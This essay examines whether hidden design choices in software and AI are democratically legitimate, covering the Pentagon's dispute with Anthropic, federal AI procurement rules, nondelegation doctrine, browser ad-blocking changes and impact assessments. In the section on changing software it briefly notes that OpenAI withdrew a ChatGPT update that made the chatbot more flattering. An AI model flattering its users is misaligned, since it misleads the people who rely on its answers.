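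These exercises made only minor changes to the actual rules, perhaps partly because most people agree that a chatbot should be honest and not help with crimes. The companies also chose the questions, the participants and which results to accept, and they don't have to explain why they ignore a popular proposal. Neither exercise covered the most consequential uses of these models, such as military use.

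### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. The government then ordered agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The label restricts how other companies can use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

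Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation under one law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

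The government has a serious argument about democracy. Voters elect the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may act within the law, but they do not elect Anthropic. A company that can forbid a lawful operation has power over national defence without being responsible for it. Many people who support Anthropic would be alarmed if a different company refused to let the military defend an ally because its founder disliked the policy. The security argument also has some basis, since training can change what a model refuses to do and a buyer cannot easily inspect the result. But every developer can change its models this way, so the security argument does not explain why only Anthropic received the label.

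Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and a developer is well placed to know that. It also pointed out that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, and a model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. "Any lawful use" therefore permits things that Congress has never considered. A company is normally free to decide what it sells and on what terms, and the government could have bought another model without restricting Anthropic's business with other contractors.

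A contract could set the limits instead. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's talks collapsed. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, but its published terms barred OpenAI's system from directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement held the department to the rules as they stood at the time. Those rules do not ban autonomous weapons but require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase about as vague as the AI Act's wording. Contracts also bind only the parties, who can renegotiate them, and the public usually sees only what the parties choose to release.

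Congress is the best body to set these limits. It could ban some uses for every supplier after a public debate, and openly authorise others. But it is slow, and much of the military's use of AI is classified. Until Congress acts, a company should be able to refuse to sell its model for uses it considers dangerous, and the government should be able to choose another supplier. Refusing would not give the company a veto over what the military does with other models.

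### Federal purchases that prescribe a model's answers

While the Pentagon objected to the values a seller had built into a model, the White House used federal purchasing to promote some of its own. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that lets federal agencies buy only large language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when answering factual questions. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

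The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Contracts must make compliance a condition, and vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. The order lets a company show compliance by disclosing its written specifications or test results, so a document like the Model Spec can serve as evidence.

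In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a broader clause for its main purchasing programme. The clause would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and forbid the system to refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, such as Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

The order responded to a real problem. In 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms because the company had tried to make its results more diverse without telling users. The order is also much more open than Wisconsin's purchase of COMPAS, since anyone can read which values the government wants. But it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideological dogma it forbids and gives no example from the right. It also gives no test for neutrality.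 If a federal employee asks a model whether a tax cut helped the economy, economists will disagree about which answer is neutral, and the agency that holds the contract will have the most say in deciding.

The order may also affect people outside the government. A developer that trains one model for all its customers might change the answers everyone gets to keep its federal contracts. It could instead give agencies a separate version with different instructions, which would cost more but leave the public's version unchanged. The order does not require companies to tell the public which they have done.

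## Are hidden design choices undemocratic?

Voters who dislike the White House's rule on neutral language models know whom to blame, but they have no such target for the treatment of gender in COMPAS. A critic who calls hidden choices of this kind undemocratic could argue as follows:

1. Some design choices distribute rights and burdens among people.
2. Choices of that kind need public authorisation, public reasons and a way for people to challenge them.
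3. Engineering, purchasing and standard-setting usually supply none of these.
4. Once engineers have built the choices in, they are hard to see and costly to reverse.

Therefore, these choices lack democratic legitimacy.

A decision has democratic legitimacy if who made it and how they made it give people good reason to accept it as binding, even when they would have decided differently. Mulligan and Bamberger come close to this argument when they write that a government abdicates its responsibility for policymaking by leaving design decisions to vendors. The claim that design choices are hard to see and hard to undo is not strictly necessary to the argument, since a choice made without authority or reasons would lack legitimacy even if it were easy to undo. But it answers the objection that the public can correct whatever it dislikes.

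### Which choices matter

An engineer who builds a benefits system makes thousands of decisions, and most of them don't affect anyone's claim. She picks a database, names the variables and decides how often to make backups. If each of these decisions needed a public hearing, no agency would finish a program, and people would stop attending before the hearings reached the decisions that matter.

A choice can look purely technical and still matter a great deal. The Knight Institute's essay on regulating AI mentions an automatic soap dispenser that a person with dark skin cannot trigger because of how its light sensor is calibrated. It suggests judging AI systems by how they alter "the distribution of resources and respect".

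That test alone is too broad, because almost every product suits some people better than others. It also helps to ask whether informed people could reasonably disagree about the choice. Nobody wants a dispenser that fails to detect dark skin, so its maker should test and fix it, and a vote would add nothing. The same is true of the ballot layout in Sarasota County, which nobody would have defended. But people will still disagree about where to set a fraud threshold after all the testing is done.

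So most technical choices can stay with engineers. The critic can accept this, since she claimed only that some choices distribute rights and burdens. But in practice, someone who understands both the program and the people it affects has to look through thousands of decisions to find the few that matter.

### Leaving the details to experts

Important choices do not always need a vote. Legislatures have long left details to experts, and few voters want to decide how much lead may be in tap water. In *The Administrative State in the Twenty-First Century*, Tushnet (2021) recounts how the American reformers known as the Progressives defended this practice. They argued that legislators reacted to new problems too late and lacked the knowledge to solve them, so legislators should name a general field, such as workplace safety, and leave the rest to an agency. One modern statute requires standards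 that protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety" and leaves the agency to work out what that means.

American courts allow Congress to delegate policy choices to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement known as the nondelegation doctrine. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that machine learning can easily meet this requirement. A learning program cannot run until somebody gives it an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Courts have accepted "the public interest" as sufficient guidance for an agency, so a goal precise enough for a computer should also be sufficient.

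Coglianese and Lehr imagine the federal workplace safety agency drafting several possible rules. A program would simulate how profit-seeking employers would respond to each one, then pick the rule that best meets the agency's goal. Officials would still write the rules and set the goal, and they could reject the result, change the program or "pull the plug".

Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private businesses, because businesses have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a program has no such interests. They compare it to a thermometer, which officials can use to decide how cold to keep fish without handing over their authority to it. In 2004 a federal appeals court similarly let the Federal Communications Commission base its radio ownership rules on a private company's audience figures, because the Commission still decided what served the public interest.

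The comparison with a thermometer works only if somebody in authority has decided what to measure. People agree on what a thermometer should measure, and an inspector who doubts one can check it against another, but they disagree about what makes a defendant a "risk". A vendor that chooses to predict arrests instead of convictions is defining risk as well as building the tool to measure it. Coglianese and Lehr recognise this limit, writing that the worry about self-interest disappears as long as authorised government officials specify the goal. But states often hire private companies to develop sentencing software, partly for their statistical expertise, and *Privatizing Sentencing*, a 2019 note in the *Columbia Law Review*, points out that judges as well as defendants then have limited information about how it works.

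Coglianese and Lehr are also writing about what courts would allow, which is a low bar. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only a couple of times, all during the New Deal of the 1930s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) shows how little control the federal government needs over a private body that helps it. In a 2025 case, challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the financial projections of a private company that runs its telephone subsidy fund. The Court replied that it was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An official might meet that standard by signing off on a vendor's default setting she never noticed, even though she made no decision about it.

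It is also unclear how much control the government gains from the power to shut a system down. Two federal appeals courts recently disagreed about a similar power in horse racing, where a private authority can investigate and fine people and the Federal Trade Commission can reverse its penalties afterwards. One court thought this review came too late to make the authority subordinate to the government, while the other thought it was enough, at least to save the law from being struck down as a whole. By September 2026, both sides had asked the Supreme Court to step in. Software raises the same difficulty, since an agency may be able to switch off a program only after people have lost their benefits. Coglianese and Lehr concede that officials may be unable to supervise very fast systems as they run, but they think the power to change those systems later will usually satisfy the courts.

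Critics of hidden design choices have to ask for less than a public vote on each one. A legislature can set the aim, and an official who answers to it can knowingly make the choice. If a vendor made the choice and nobody in the government knew, even this weaker form of authorisation is missing.

### How well ordinary lawmaking works

A fair comparison sets software against real democratic institutions rather than an ideal legislature. Tushnet describes legislatures as gridlocked and agencies as targets for capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Most people never comment on a proposed rule. The Knight Institute's essay calls today's democracies deeply marred by economic inequality and party polarisation, and says that when they succeed, it is by muddling through.

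Officials also make policies that nobody authorised. Coglianese, in his essay in Tushnet's collection, cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office. Some granted disability benefits to fewer than 10 percent of applicants and others to more than 90 percent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain this range. Congress never decided that a disabled person's income should depend on which judge hears the case. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that researchers have documented many errors and biases in how people make decisions, alone and in groups.

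Still, a hearing that few people attend is better than no hearing. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It has to serve the public interest, take comments on its rules and defend them in court. Companies can still capture it, but Gamba and colleagues argue that these duties make that harder. The SEC proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms behind automated investment advice, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry opposed it. But the public could see what the SEC had proposed, and a future commission could revive the plan. Most New Orleans residents, by contrast, had no proposal to read when the city accepted its donated policing software.

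Software also has an advantage over officials, because investigators can experiment on it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove that a person has discriminated. A manager who rejects a female applicant may lie about the reasons or not know them. If the company uses machine learning, there are two programs. The trainer takes the company's records and a goal, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue, and produces the screener, which scores each applicant.

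An investigator can ask which records the trainer used and whether revenue was a reasonable goal. She can also give the screener the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues add that software makes some conflicts between values explicit. For example, if admitting more minority students would lower a college's average first-year grades, an algorithm can estimate the drop, and the college then has to say how large a drop it will accept.

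Kleinberg and colleagues point out that investigators generally have to run a program, not just read its code, to find out what it will do, so they need the program and its training data. They want the law to make companies and agencies keep both and open them to examination. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Eric Loomis could not get the formula that scored him, and most of the agencies that Brauneis and Goodman contacted did not have the formulas they used. The possibility of inspecting software is therefore a poor defence of how governments buy it now, though it is a good reason to change that.

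*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that the law requires less, and that an agency only has to explain an algorithm's purpose, its design and roughly how it works. In The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr say that an agency will always be able to disclose the basic terms of the objective function, even if it may keep other details secret. This is reasonable if the agency chose the objective itself, but an agency that never knew the objective cannot disclose it. Even when an agency gives reasons, a legal challenge may fail. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and Coglianese expects them to treat machine learning the same way.

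The critic was wrong, though, to say that technical processes usually provide no public safeguards. Both the Census Bureau and Europe's standards bodies took public comments. Her claim is much closer to the truth for government purchasing, where the record of the decision may cover little more than the price.

### Who can change the software

A programmer can change a setting in an afternoon, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT more flattering. If software is this easy to change, a bad design choice should do less lasting damage than a bad law.

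But the organisation that controls the software can change it much more easily than the people it affects can. The dispute over ad blockers is an example. These are small programs, called extensions, that people add to a web browser to stop advertisements from loading. Many rely on EasyList, a public blocklist that volunteers maintain. Anyone who disagrees with an entry can argue for a change, or copy the list and keep a different version.

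In 2019 Google announced that it would change how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Under the old system, an extension could examine each request a web page made and block it. Under the new system, called Manifest V3, an extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance and Chrome applies them. Google limits the number of rules. Google said the change would make the browser faster and safer. It had a case, since malicious extensions could abuse the old powers, and a study had found that about 90 percent of the request-blocking rules in EasyList, a list used by ad blockers, went unused in typical browsing. But Google, which sells more advertising than any other company, made the decision itself.

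Gamba and colleagues call this kind of change depoliticisation, meaning that a question people could argue about becomes a technical fact. People had argued about what users should be able to block. After the redesign, the answer depended partly on how many rules an extension could load, which hardly looks political. Something similar happened with which advertisements are acceptable. An industry group that Google helped found published standards in 2017, and Chrome began blocking advertisements that broke them. The group had no formal representatives of consumers or of the volunteers who maintained the lists. Anyone who wants to change the standards must now first show that they are a choice, because the industry presents them as an expert consensus.

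A user can still switch to Firefox, which kept the old system and runs the most capable blockers in full. Switching solves her problem but doesn't change the rules for everyone who stays with Chrome. EasyList still exists, but Chrome can no longer run all of it. Gamba and colleagues argue that design changes become hard to reverse in this way, because the new design takes away what people would need to build an alternative.

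Gamba and colleagues also describe how people can lose influence over a technology while it serves them better. In the 1990s and early 2000s, volunteers kept public lists of computers that sent junk email. People whose addresses were listed could see the criteria and argue about them. Then criminals began sending junk mail from huge networks of hijacked home computers, and large providers such as Google and Microsoft responded with machine-learning filters trained on their own customers' mail. People now get much less junk, but a small business whose newsletters disappear may never learn why. The industry group that coordinates standards restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. The case shows that users' satisfaction is poor evidence of democratic control, though Gamba and colleagues admit they cannot tell from their evidence whether better filtering required the loss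 of public argument.

Laws can force some of these choices into the open, but companies may respond by moving their discretion elsewhere. European rules require investment advisers to ask clients how much risk they can tolerate. Researchers who tested automated advisers found that some of the questions had no visible effect on the client's risk category. Two companies could also put the same client in the same category and recommend very different investments.

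Gamba and colleagues expect the same thing to happen with AI agents, programs that act for a user, for instance by comparing prices and placing an order. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to other services, and the company's main competitors adopted it within months. The protocol helps determine what an agent can do and which data it can use. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol and read the notes of its maintainers' meetings. But a board of large member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the foundation's budget and membership criteria. Users have no formal representation, and someone harmed by a technical decision has no procedure for contesting it.

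This is more a warning than a finding, because controlling the budget doesn't necessarily mean controlling each technical decision, and anyone can still run the protocol on their own computer. Gamba and colleagues chose only four earlier technologies to compare, and they leave open whether giving users more power is always good, since some would use it to hurt people. But other internet bodies already do more for users. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, puts users' interests above those of the people who make the pages. The foundation could adopt a similar rule now, before thousands of companies build products around the current design.

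Software can be changed quickly, but this answers the charge that hidden design choices are undemocratic only when the people who can change it have a reason to listen to those it affects. Quick changes can also make hidden choices harder to notice. A legislature that changes a speed limit leaves a public record, while a company can change a setting and change it back within days without telling anyone.

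### A secret setting that voters would have chosen

Suppose an engineer at a car company secretly sets the speed limiters in a country's cars to 55 miles per hour, the same limit voters would have chosen in a referendum after a full debate. The limiters therefore restrict cars exactly as the vote would have.

Someone who cares only about results will see nothing wrong. But people who object to hidden design choices may have three different complaints in mind: that the wrong people decided, that nobody knew about the decision, or that nobody can disobey it. Changing who sets the limit, and how, separates them:

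| How the country gets its limit of 55 | Wrong people decided | Nobody knew | Nobody can disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer sets limiters secretly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer sets limiters and announces it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minister with legal power sets limiters secretly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voters choose limiters in a referendum | No | No | Yes |
| Voters choose road signs in a referendum | No | No | No |

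The engineer had no authority to choose a limit for the country, and announcing it would not give her any. She matched the voters' wishes by luck, and would still have picked 55 if they had wanted 65. The people who wanted 65 also have a grievance, because after losing a referendum they could have campaigned for another one, but the engineer gave them nothing to campaign against. Still, her agreement with the voters makes the problem easier to repair, since once they find out, they can adopt 55 themselves without anyone having to alter a car.

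In real cases, nobody knows what the public would have chosen until somebody asks. The public rankings that OpenAI collected are some evidence that its rules are reasonable, but they do not give the company the authority to write rules for everyone.

Secrecy is a separate problem, because an official can have full legal authority and still hide how she uses it. Britain's notice to Apple was based on a statute that Parliament had debated, but users were not supposed to learn about the notice. Publishing a decision solves this problem, unless there is a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't help if the wrong people made the decision.

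Brownsword's main concern is that people would lose the ability to disobey, even after a free and open vote. In *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (2024), he describes people as torn between their discontent with law and their wish to keep governance human. In his example, members of an imaginary golf club, Westways, damage the greens by driving carts onto them. The club first introduces a fine, but some members treat it as the price of driving on the greens. It then installs cameras, but they miss parts of the course, and members can bribe the man watching the screens with a couple of beers. Finally, the club modifies the carts so that they stop if anyone drives too close to a green.

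The greens are safe, and if the members agreed to the change, any remaining problem is not due to secrecy or a lack of authority. But the members can no longer behave well by choice. Brownsword thinks that someone who can do only the right thing deserves no credit for doing it. Ződi and Bódig similarly hold that guidance is normative, telling people what they ought to do, only as long as they can ignore it in practice. In *Law’s Imperfect Governance* (2025), Brownsword warns that replacing law with technical solutions may make people and their agency less important.

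This is a serious moral complaint, but it is only partly about democracy, since a majority can vote for a limiter as legitimately as for a prison sentence. Democracy is at issue because a majority that makes disobedience impossible also stops everyone who later disagrees from protesting by breaking the law. In *Technological management and the rule of law* (2016), Brownsword asks what further conditions a community might set before accepting this kind of control. A sensible one would be not to use it for rules that people sometimes have good reason to break. Few passengers mind an airport gate that stays shut until they scan a boarding pass, because hardly anyone needs to get through without one, but a driver taking someone to hospital may need to go faster than 55.

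## Putting design choices through public procedure

Mulligan and Bamberger want officials who govern through technology to know that they are doing so, understand the technology, give their reasons in public and leave room for later changes, but they do not ask for a public vote on every design choice. They set out four rules to this effect in *Saving Governance-By-Design*. The next year, in *Procurement as Policy*, they explained how American administrative law could enforce some of these rules.

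### What the four rules ask of an official

Mulligan and Bamberger want officials to design with modesty and restraint, so that people can still change the result. Before ordering a speed limiter, an official who wants slower driving should ask whether a warning sound would be enough. If she orders the limiter, she should ask whether an ambulance driver can override it.

They also want her to prioritize human and public rights, including those unrelated to her own aim. If she orders limiters to save lives, for example, she must also consider the drivers' privacy.

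These two rules can conflict. Letting counties switch off the audio ballot on their voting machines would make the design more flexible, but blind voters would lose their secret ballot in any county that did so. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger ask for flexibility only "wherever possible", so an official still has to decide which protections nobody should be able to switch off.

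Regulators also need technical expertise and enough authority to weigh values outside their main mission. Mulligan and Bamberger think an agency should not govern through technology unless it has both. An agency without engineers can hire some, borrow them from another agency or consult outside experts, but only the legislature can widen the agency's authority.

Mulligan and Bamberger's last rule is to keep policymaking public. Normally an agency takes comments on a policy and then carries it out. With software, people make policy when they design a system, when they configure it and while it runs, so Mulligan and Bamberger want the public to have a say at each stage. An agency that took comments before buying a fraud detection program would need to take them again before lowering the program's cutoff for flagging fraud.

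### A test from administrative law

To pick out the choices that need public reasons, Mulligan and Bamberger first set aside systems that mainly support management, such as software that monitors network security or tracks supplies. For other systems, they look for two signs that a design choice is really policy:

- It limits what the agency or its staff can later decide about people's legal rights and duties.
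- It selects one way of carrying out the law over another because of a value judgment, when neither the statute nor science requires that choice.

Both signs come from cases about ordinary written rules. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), the federal parole board had adopted guidelines without public comment. The guidelines included a table, much like a risk-scoring program on paper, that sorted prisoners by six classes of offence and four classes of a score based on their records, and set a narrow range of months for each group to serve. The board called the guidelines a general statement of policy. The court answered that computing the score was "a purely mechanical operation" with significant consequences, so the public should have had a chance to comment.

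The value judgment was clearer in *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which concerned a dealer in lions and tigers. A regulation required fencing appropriate to the animals, and the department told inspectors in an internal memo to insist on eight feet. Judge Richard Posner held that the department could not derive the eight-foot requirement from the regulation by interpretation alone. Because other heights might have been equally reasonable, he concluded that the department had made a new rule and should have taken public comments on it.

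Agencies buy most of their software, and contracts are exempt from notice and comment. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that an agency can still make a reasoned decision through other procedures, as long as it leaves a record that a court can review. The record should explain the system's purpose, why the agency chose its data, the model's assumptions, and how staff will work with the results.

Courts have already demanded some of this for older models. In 1990 one court sent back a decision on carbon monoxide monitors in mines because the regulators had considered only one of the two kinds of error the monitors could make. In 2007 another faulted the agency that limits truckers' hours for not disclosing the method behind its model of driver fatigue. But judges do not always go this far. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a 2005 ruling against the Forest Service, which had not checked on the ground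 whether its model of logging and wildlife was right. A larger panel of the same court overruled that decision in 2008.

An agency also has to justify its system, not just explain how it works. If a program flags a claimant because she has moved house twice in a year, the agency can explain the result by pointing to the moves, but it must also say why moving house should count against anyone.

Even if judges accept the test, the federal statute does not bind states, so a lawsuit over Wisconsin's use of COMPAS would need a similar rule in state law.

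### An easy case and a hard one

The cutoff in a fraud program is an easy case. Suppose a statute requires an agency to investigate "suspicious" claims, and the agency orders its staff to hold payment on every claim that scores above 70. A caseworker can no longer pay a high-scoring claimant she has good reason to trust, and the word "suspicious" gives no basis for choosing 70 over 60 or 80. The agency should disclose how many honest claimants it expects to delay and why it accepts that number. Like the IRS, it may have good reason to keep the exact cutoff secret.

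Software that decides which claims staff should handle first is harder to classify. Suppose a team has 60 simple claims that take an hour each and 10 complicated ones that take six hours each. The team handles claims one after another and gets through 20 hours of work a day.

| Average wait | Simple claims first | Complicated claims first |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2.0 days | 4.1 days |
| Simple claims | 1.5 days | 4.5 days |
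| Complicated claims | 4.7 days | 1.7 days |

A vendor would probably put the simple claims first, because that halves the average wait. But if new simple claims keep arriving, people with complicated ones could wait for months.

The agency has chosen a shorter average wait over quicker help for people in complicated situations, and neither the law nor the data required this. It can argue that the software only manages its workload, since nobody loses a benefit and supervisors can move any file to the front. Whether the software also limits discretion depends on how staff use it. The agency could record for three months how often supervisors change the order. If they almost never do, the software's order is in effect final, and the agency should defend it in public. The *Pickus* court likewise looked at the practical effect of the parole guidelines, whatever the board called them.

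### Shared technical teams

Few agencies could apply this test with their present staff. Organ transplantation is one field that has long had the expertise. The national transplant network relies on committees of specialists to decide how its software should rank patients, and it publishes the factors and their weights. These procedures did not prevent a serious mistake. For years, many hospitals measured kidney function with a formula that adjusted the results of Black patients, which could make their disease look milder and delay their progress on the waiting list. The network banned the formula in 2022 and later told hospitals to restore the lost waiting time.

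A 2018 New York City law created a task force to recommend how the city should review automated systems across all its agencies. In April 2019, two members testified that the city had not yet identified a single system for them. The task force published general recommendations that November. Mulligan and Bamberger suspect that agencies found this broad remit more threatening than they would have found a review of one field that included experts from that field.

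They preferred a central team that could lend experts to agencies and write shared guidance. The team could build on existing law, which regulates some predictive tools. For example, lenders that use age in a credit score must base the score on real data and revalidate it periodically. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer with two equally valid hiring tests should use the one that disadvantages protected groups less.

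Their models were two teams that the Obama administration set up in 2014. The US Digital Service, in the White House, brought in engineers and designers for limited periods. 18F, in the General Services Administration, worked for agencies that paid for its help. It also built prototypes so that people could comment on something they could see and use. But in 2016 the General Services Administration's inspector general found that 18F had lost more than $31 million because it failed to recover its costs. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, report that the two teams did overlapping work and risked giving agencies conflicting advice.

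The Biden administration had made over 200 AI-related hires by the end of July 2024, and its hiring guidance listed skill in designing for values such as privacy and equity alongside technical skills.

A new president could easily undo both teams because Congress had created neither. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, the Department of Government Efficiency. The administration dismissed dozens of the service's staff in February, and 21 others resigned in protest. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F. Mulligan and Bamberger wrote afterwards that "rogue technologists" were disregarding the law, but that governments would still need technologists. That is true, but a central team with access to many agencies' systems can also help a president bypass those agencies'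 usual procedures. Congress would have to define such a team's powers as well as protect its budget.

### Impact assessments and political visibility

An impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people, done before or during the system's use. The agency still makes the decision, but its officials have to consider effects outside their main mission and explain their choice. Environmental assessments have worked this way since the 1970s, and many of the court cases that Mulligan and Bamberger rely on concern them or similar studies of costs and benefits.

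A published assessment can also show people that a design choice is political, which disclosing the code usually cannot do. In the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe said that ProPublica had failed to account for different rates of reoffending among Black and white defendants. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that whether a fair score should account for those rates is a political question, but Northpointe presented the disagreement as a statistical mistake by ProPublica. A simulation could show people how many defendants of each race would stay in jail under each definition of fairness. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that deciding which questions are political is also a political judgment, so they do not want to leave it to the experts who write the assessment.

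Julie Cohen and the law professor Ari Waldman distrust this method. As Mulligan and Bamberger describe the argument, assessments can let companies hide predatory behaviour behind the appearance of proper procedure, while people who understand privacy or racial equality lose influence to people who fill in forms. Cohen and Waldman call regulators' wider tendency to adopt the methods and outlook of corporate management "regulatory managerialism".

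Good evidence for this worry comes from New York City, where employers must publish a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because it leaves employers to judge whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered. The law also sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

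Mulligan and Bamberger recommend human rights impact assessments, which start from the people affected and involve them in the work. Their earlier research suggests that the staff who carry out an assessment matter at least as much as the form they fill in. Since 2002, federal agencies have had to assess the privacy effects of new systems that hold personal information. When Homeland Security and the State Department each adopted chips that a radio reader can scan, Homeland Security examined the risks, but the State Department did not discuss risks or alternative technologies. Mulligan and Bamberger concluded that the assessments worked best when experts from several fields carried them out, though an agency that has dismissed those experts can still complete the form.

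### Federal rules on agencies' use of AI

The most ambitious American attempt to require assessments was a memo that the White House budget office sent to agencies in March 2024. For AI that affected people's rights or safety, agencies had to assess the impact, test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. If the system affected rights, they also had to consult the affected communities, look for discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a human alternative where practicable. A second memo that autumn told agencies to make sure vendors gave them the information and access they needed to do this.

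Mulligan and Bamberger particularly like the first memo's focus on use cases. Agencies had to examine what happened when they used a program for a particular purpose, such as deciding benefits, instead of judging the program by itself. A face-matching program, for example, would need a separate assessment for police work.

Agencies had struggled with the simpler duty of listing the AI they used. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reviewed lists from 20 agencies and found gaps or errors in 15. A year later agencies reported more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 as affecting rights or safety. They were supposed to meet the new requirements by December 2024 or stop using the systems, but the budget office allowed extra time for most of the 227. These figures show that agencies could identify the uses that needed assessment, but are little evidence of the quality of the assessments.

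The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025, before most of those extensions had run out. The new rules are less of a reversal than the administration's rhetoric suggested. Agencies must still publish lists of their AI, and for "high-impact" uses they must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. But the administration dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and the option of choosing a human instead. It gave agencies until April 2026 to comply. Under both sets of rules, requirements can be waived by an agency's own AI chief, whose job also includes promoting AI.

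### The case against a single AI regulator

In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger present the Biden administration's policies as examples of their principles in practice. Mulligan helped run some of those policies as a senior White House technology official in 2023 and 2024. They disclose this and say they are not claiming that their research drove the administration's approach. The article is a knowledgeable account of what the administration wanted, but it mostly describes what officials ordered and set up, and gives little evidence of how much this changed the systems agencies used.

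Mulligan and Bamberger also argue against creating a single agency to regulate AI, which several senators and the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, supported in 2023 and 2024. The senators feared that rich companies would exploit the gaps between many regulators. Mulligan and Bamberger reply that AI is a method used in almost every industry, unlike aviation, which was a new industry when it got its own regulator. Health officials already know what discrimination looks like in a hospital, and Congress has given them power to act on it. In 2024, for instance, the health department used an existing civil rights law to require hospitals and insurers to take reasonable steps against discrimination by AI tools used in patient care. Mulligan and Bamberger add that a few wealthy companies could capture a specialised agency more easily than many agencies that also oversee other industries.

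This is convincing for AI that approves loans or reads medical scans, but less so for general-purpose models, because no health or banking regulator is responsible for how a chatbot behaves across all its uses. The AI Safety Institute, which Mulligan and Bamberger praise, was a partial answer. This central group of experts advised agencies and tested new models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its work in 2025. Without legal powers, such a body depends on the companies' consent and the president's support.

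### The consultation on open model weights

The article's best example of a public decision about design concerns model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. In 2023 President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study whether the government should restrict publication of the most powerful models' weights.

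Until then, the debate had mainly been about whether open weights would help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The agency held public meetings and invited comments, which brought in other concerns, such as competition and scientific research. In July 2024 it recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence that the added risk from open weights justified restrictions, but advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

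Mulligan and Bamberger consider this a model of modesty and restraint. The agency asked whether to regulate through design at all, a question they had found governments rarely ask, and it published its reasons. But leaving developers free to publish weights preserves only some kinds of flexibility, because the government can introduce restrictions later but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The plan also relied on officials continuing to watch for new risks, and President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

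### Local votes on surveillance technology

City councils have more experience than the federal government of voting on particular technologies. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, the law professor Catherine Crump (2016) explains why such votes were needed. A Seattle council member found drones on a table at a committee meeting, asked where they had come from, and was told that the council had approved them two years earlier. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would link the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, elected officials were only dimly aware that an agency they supervised had introduced face recognition.

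Crump blames the way the federal government pays for such equipment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it set up grant programmes to help states and cities prevent terrorism. Two of these programmes alone awarded more than $18 billion between 2003 and 2014, though not all of it went to surveillance. The grants did not require elected officials to understand what the police were buying, and the police could also use the equipment against ordinary crime.

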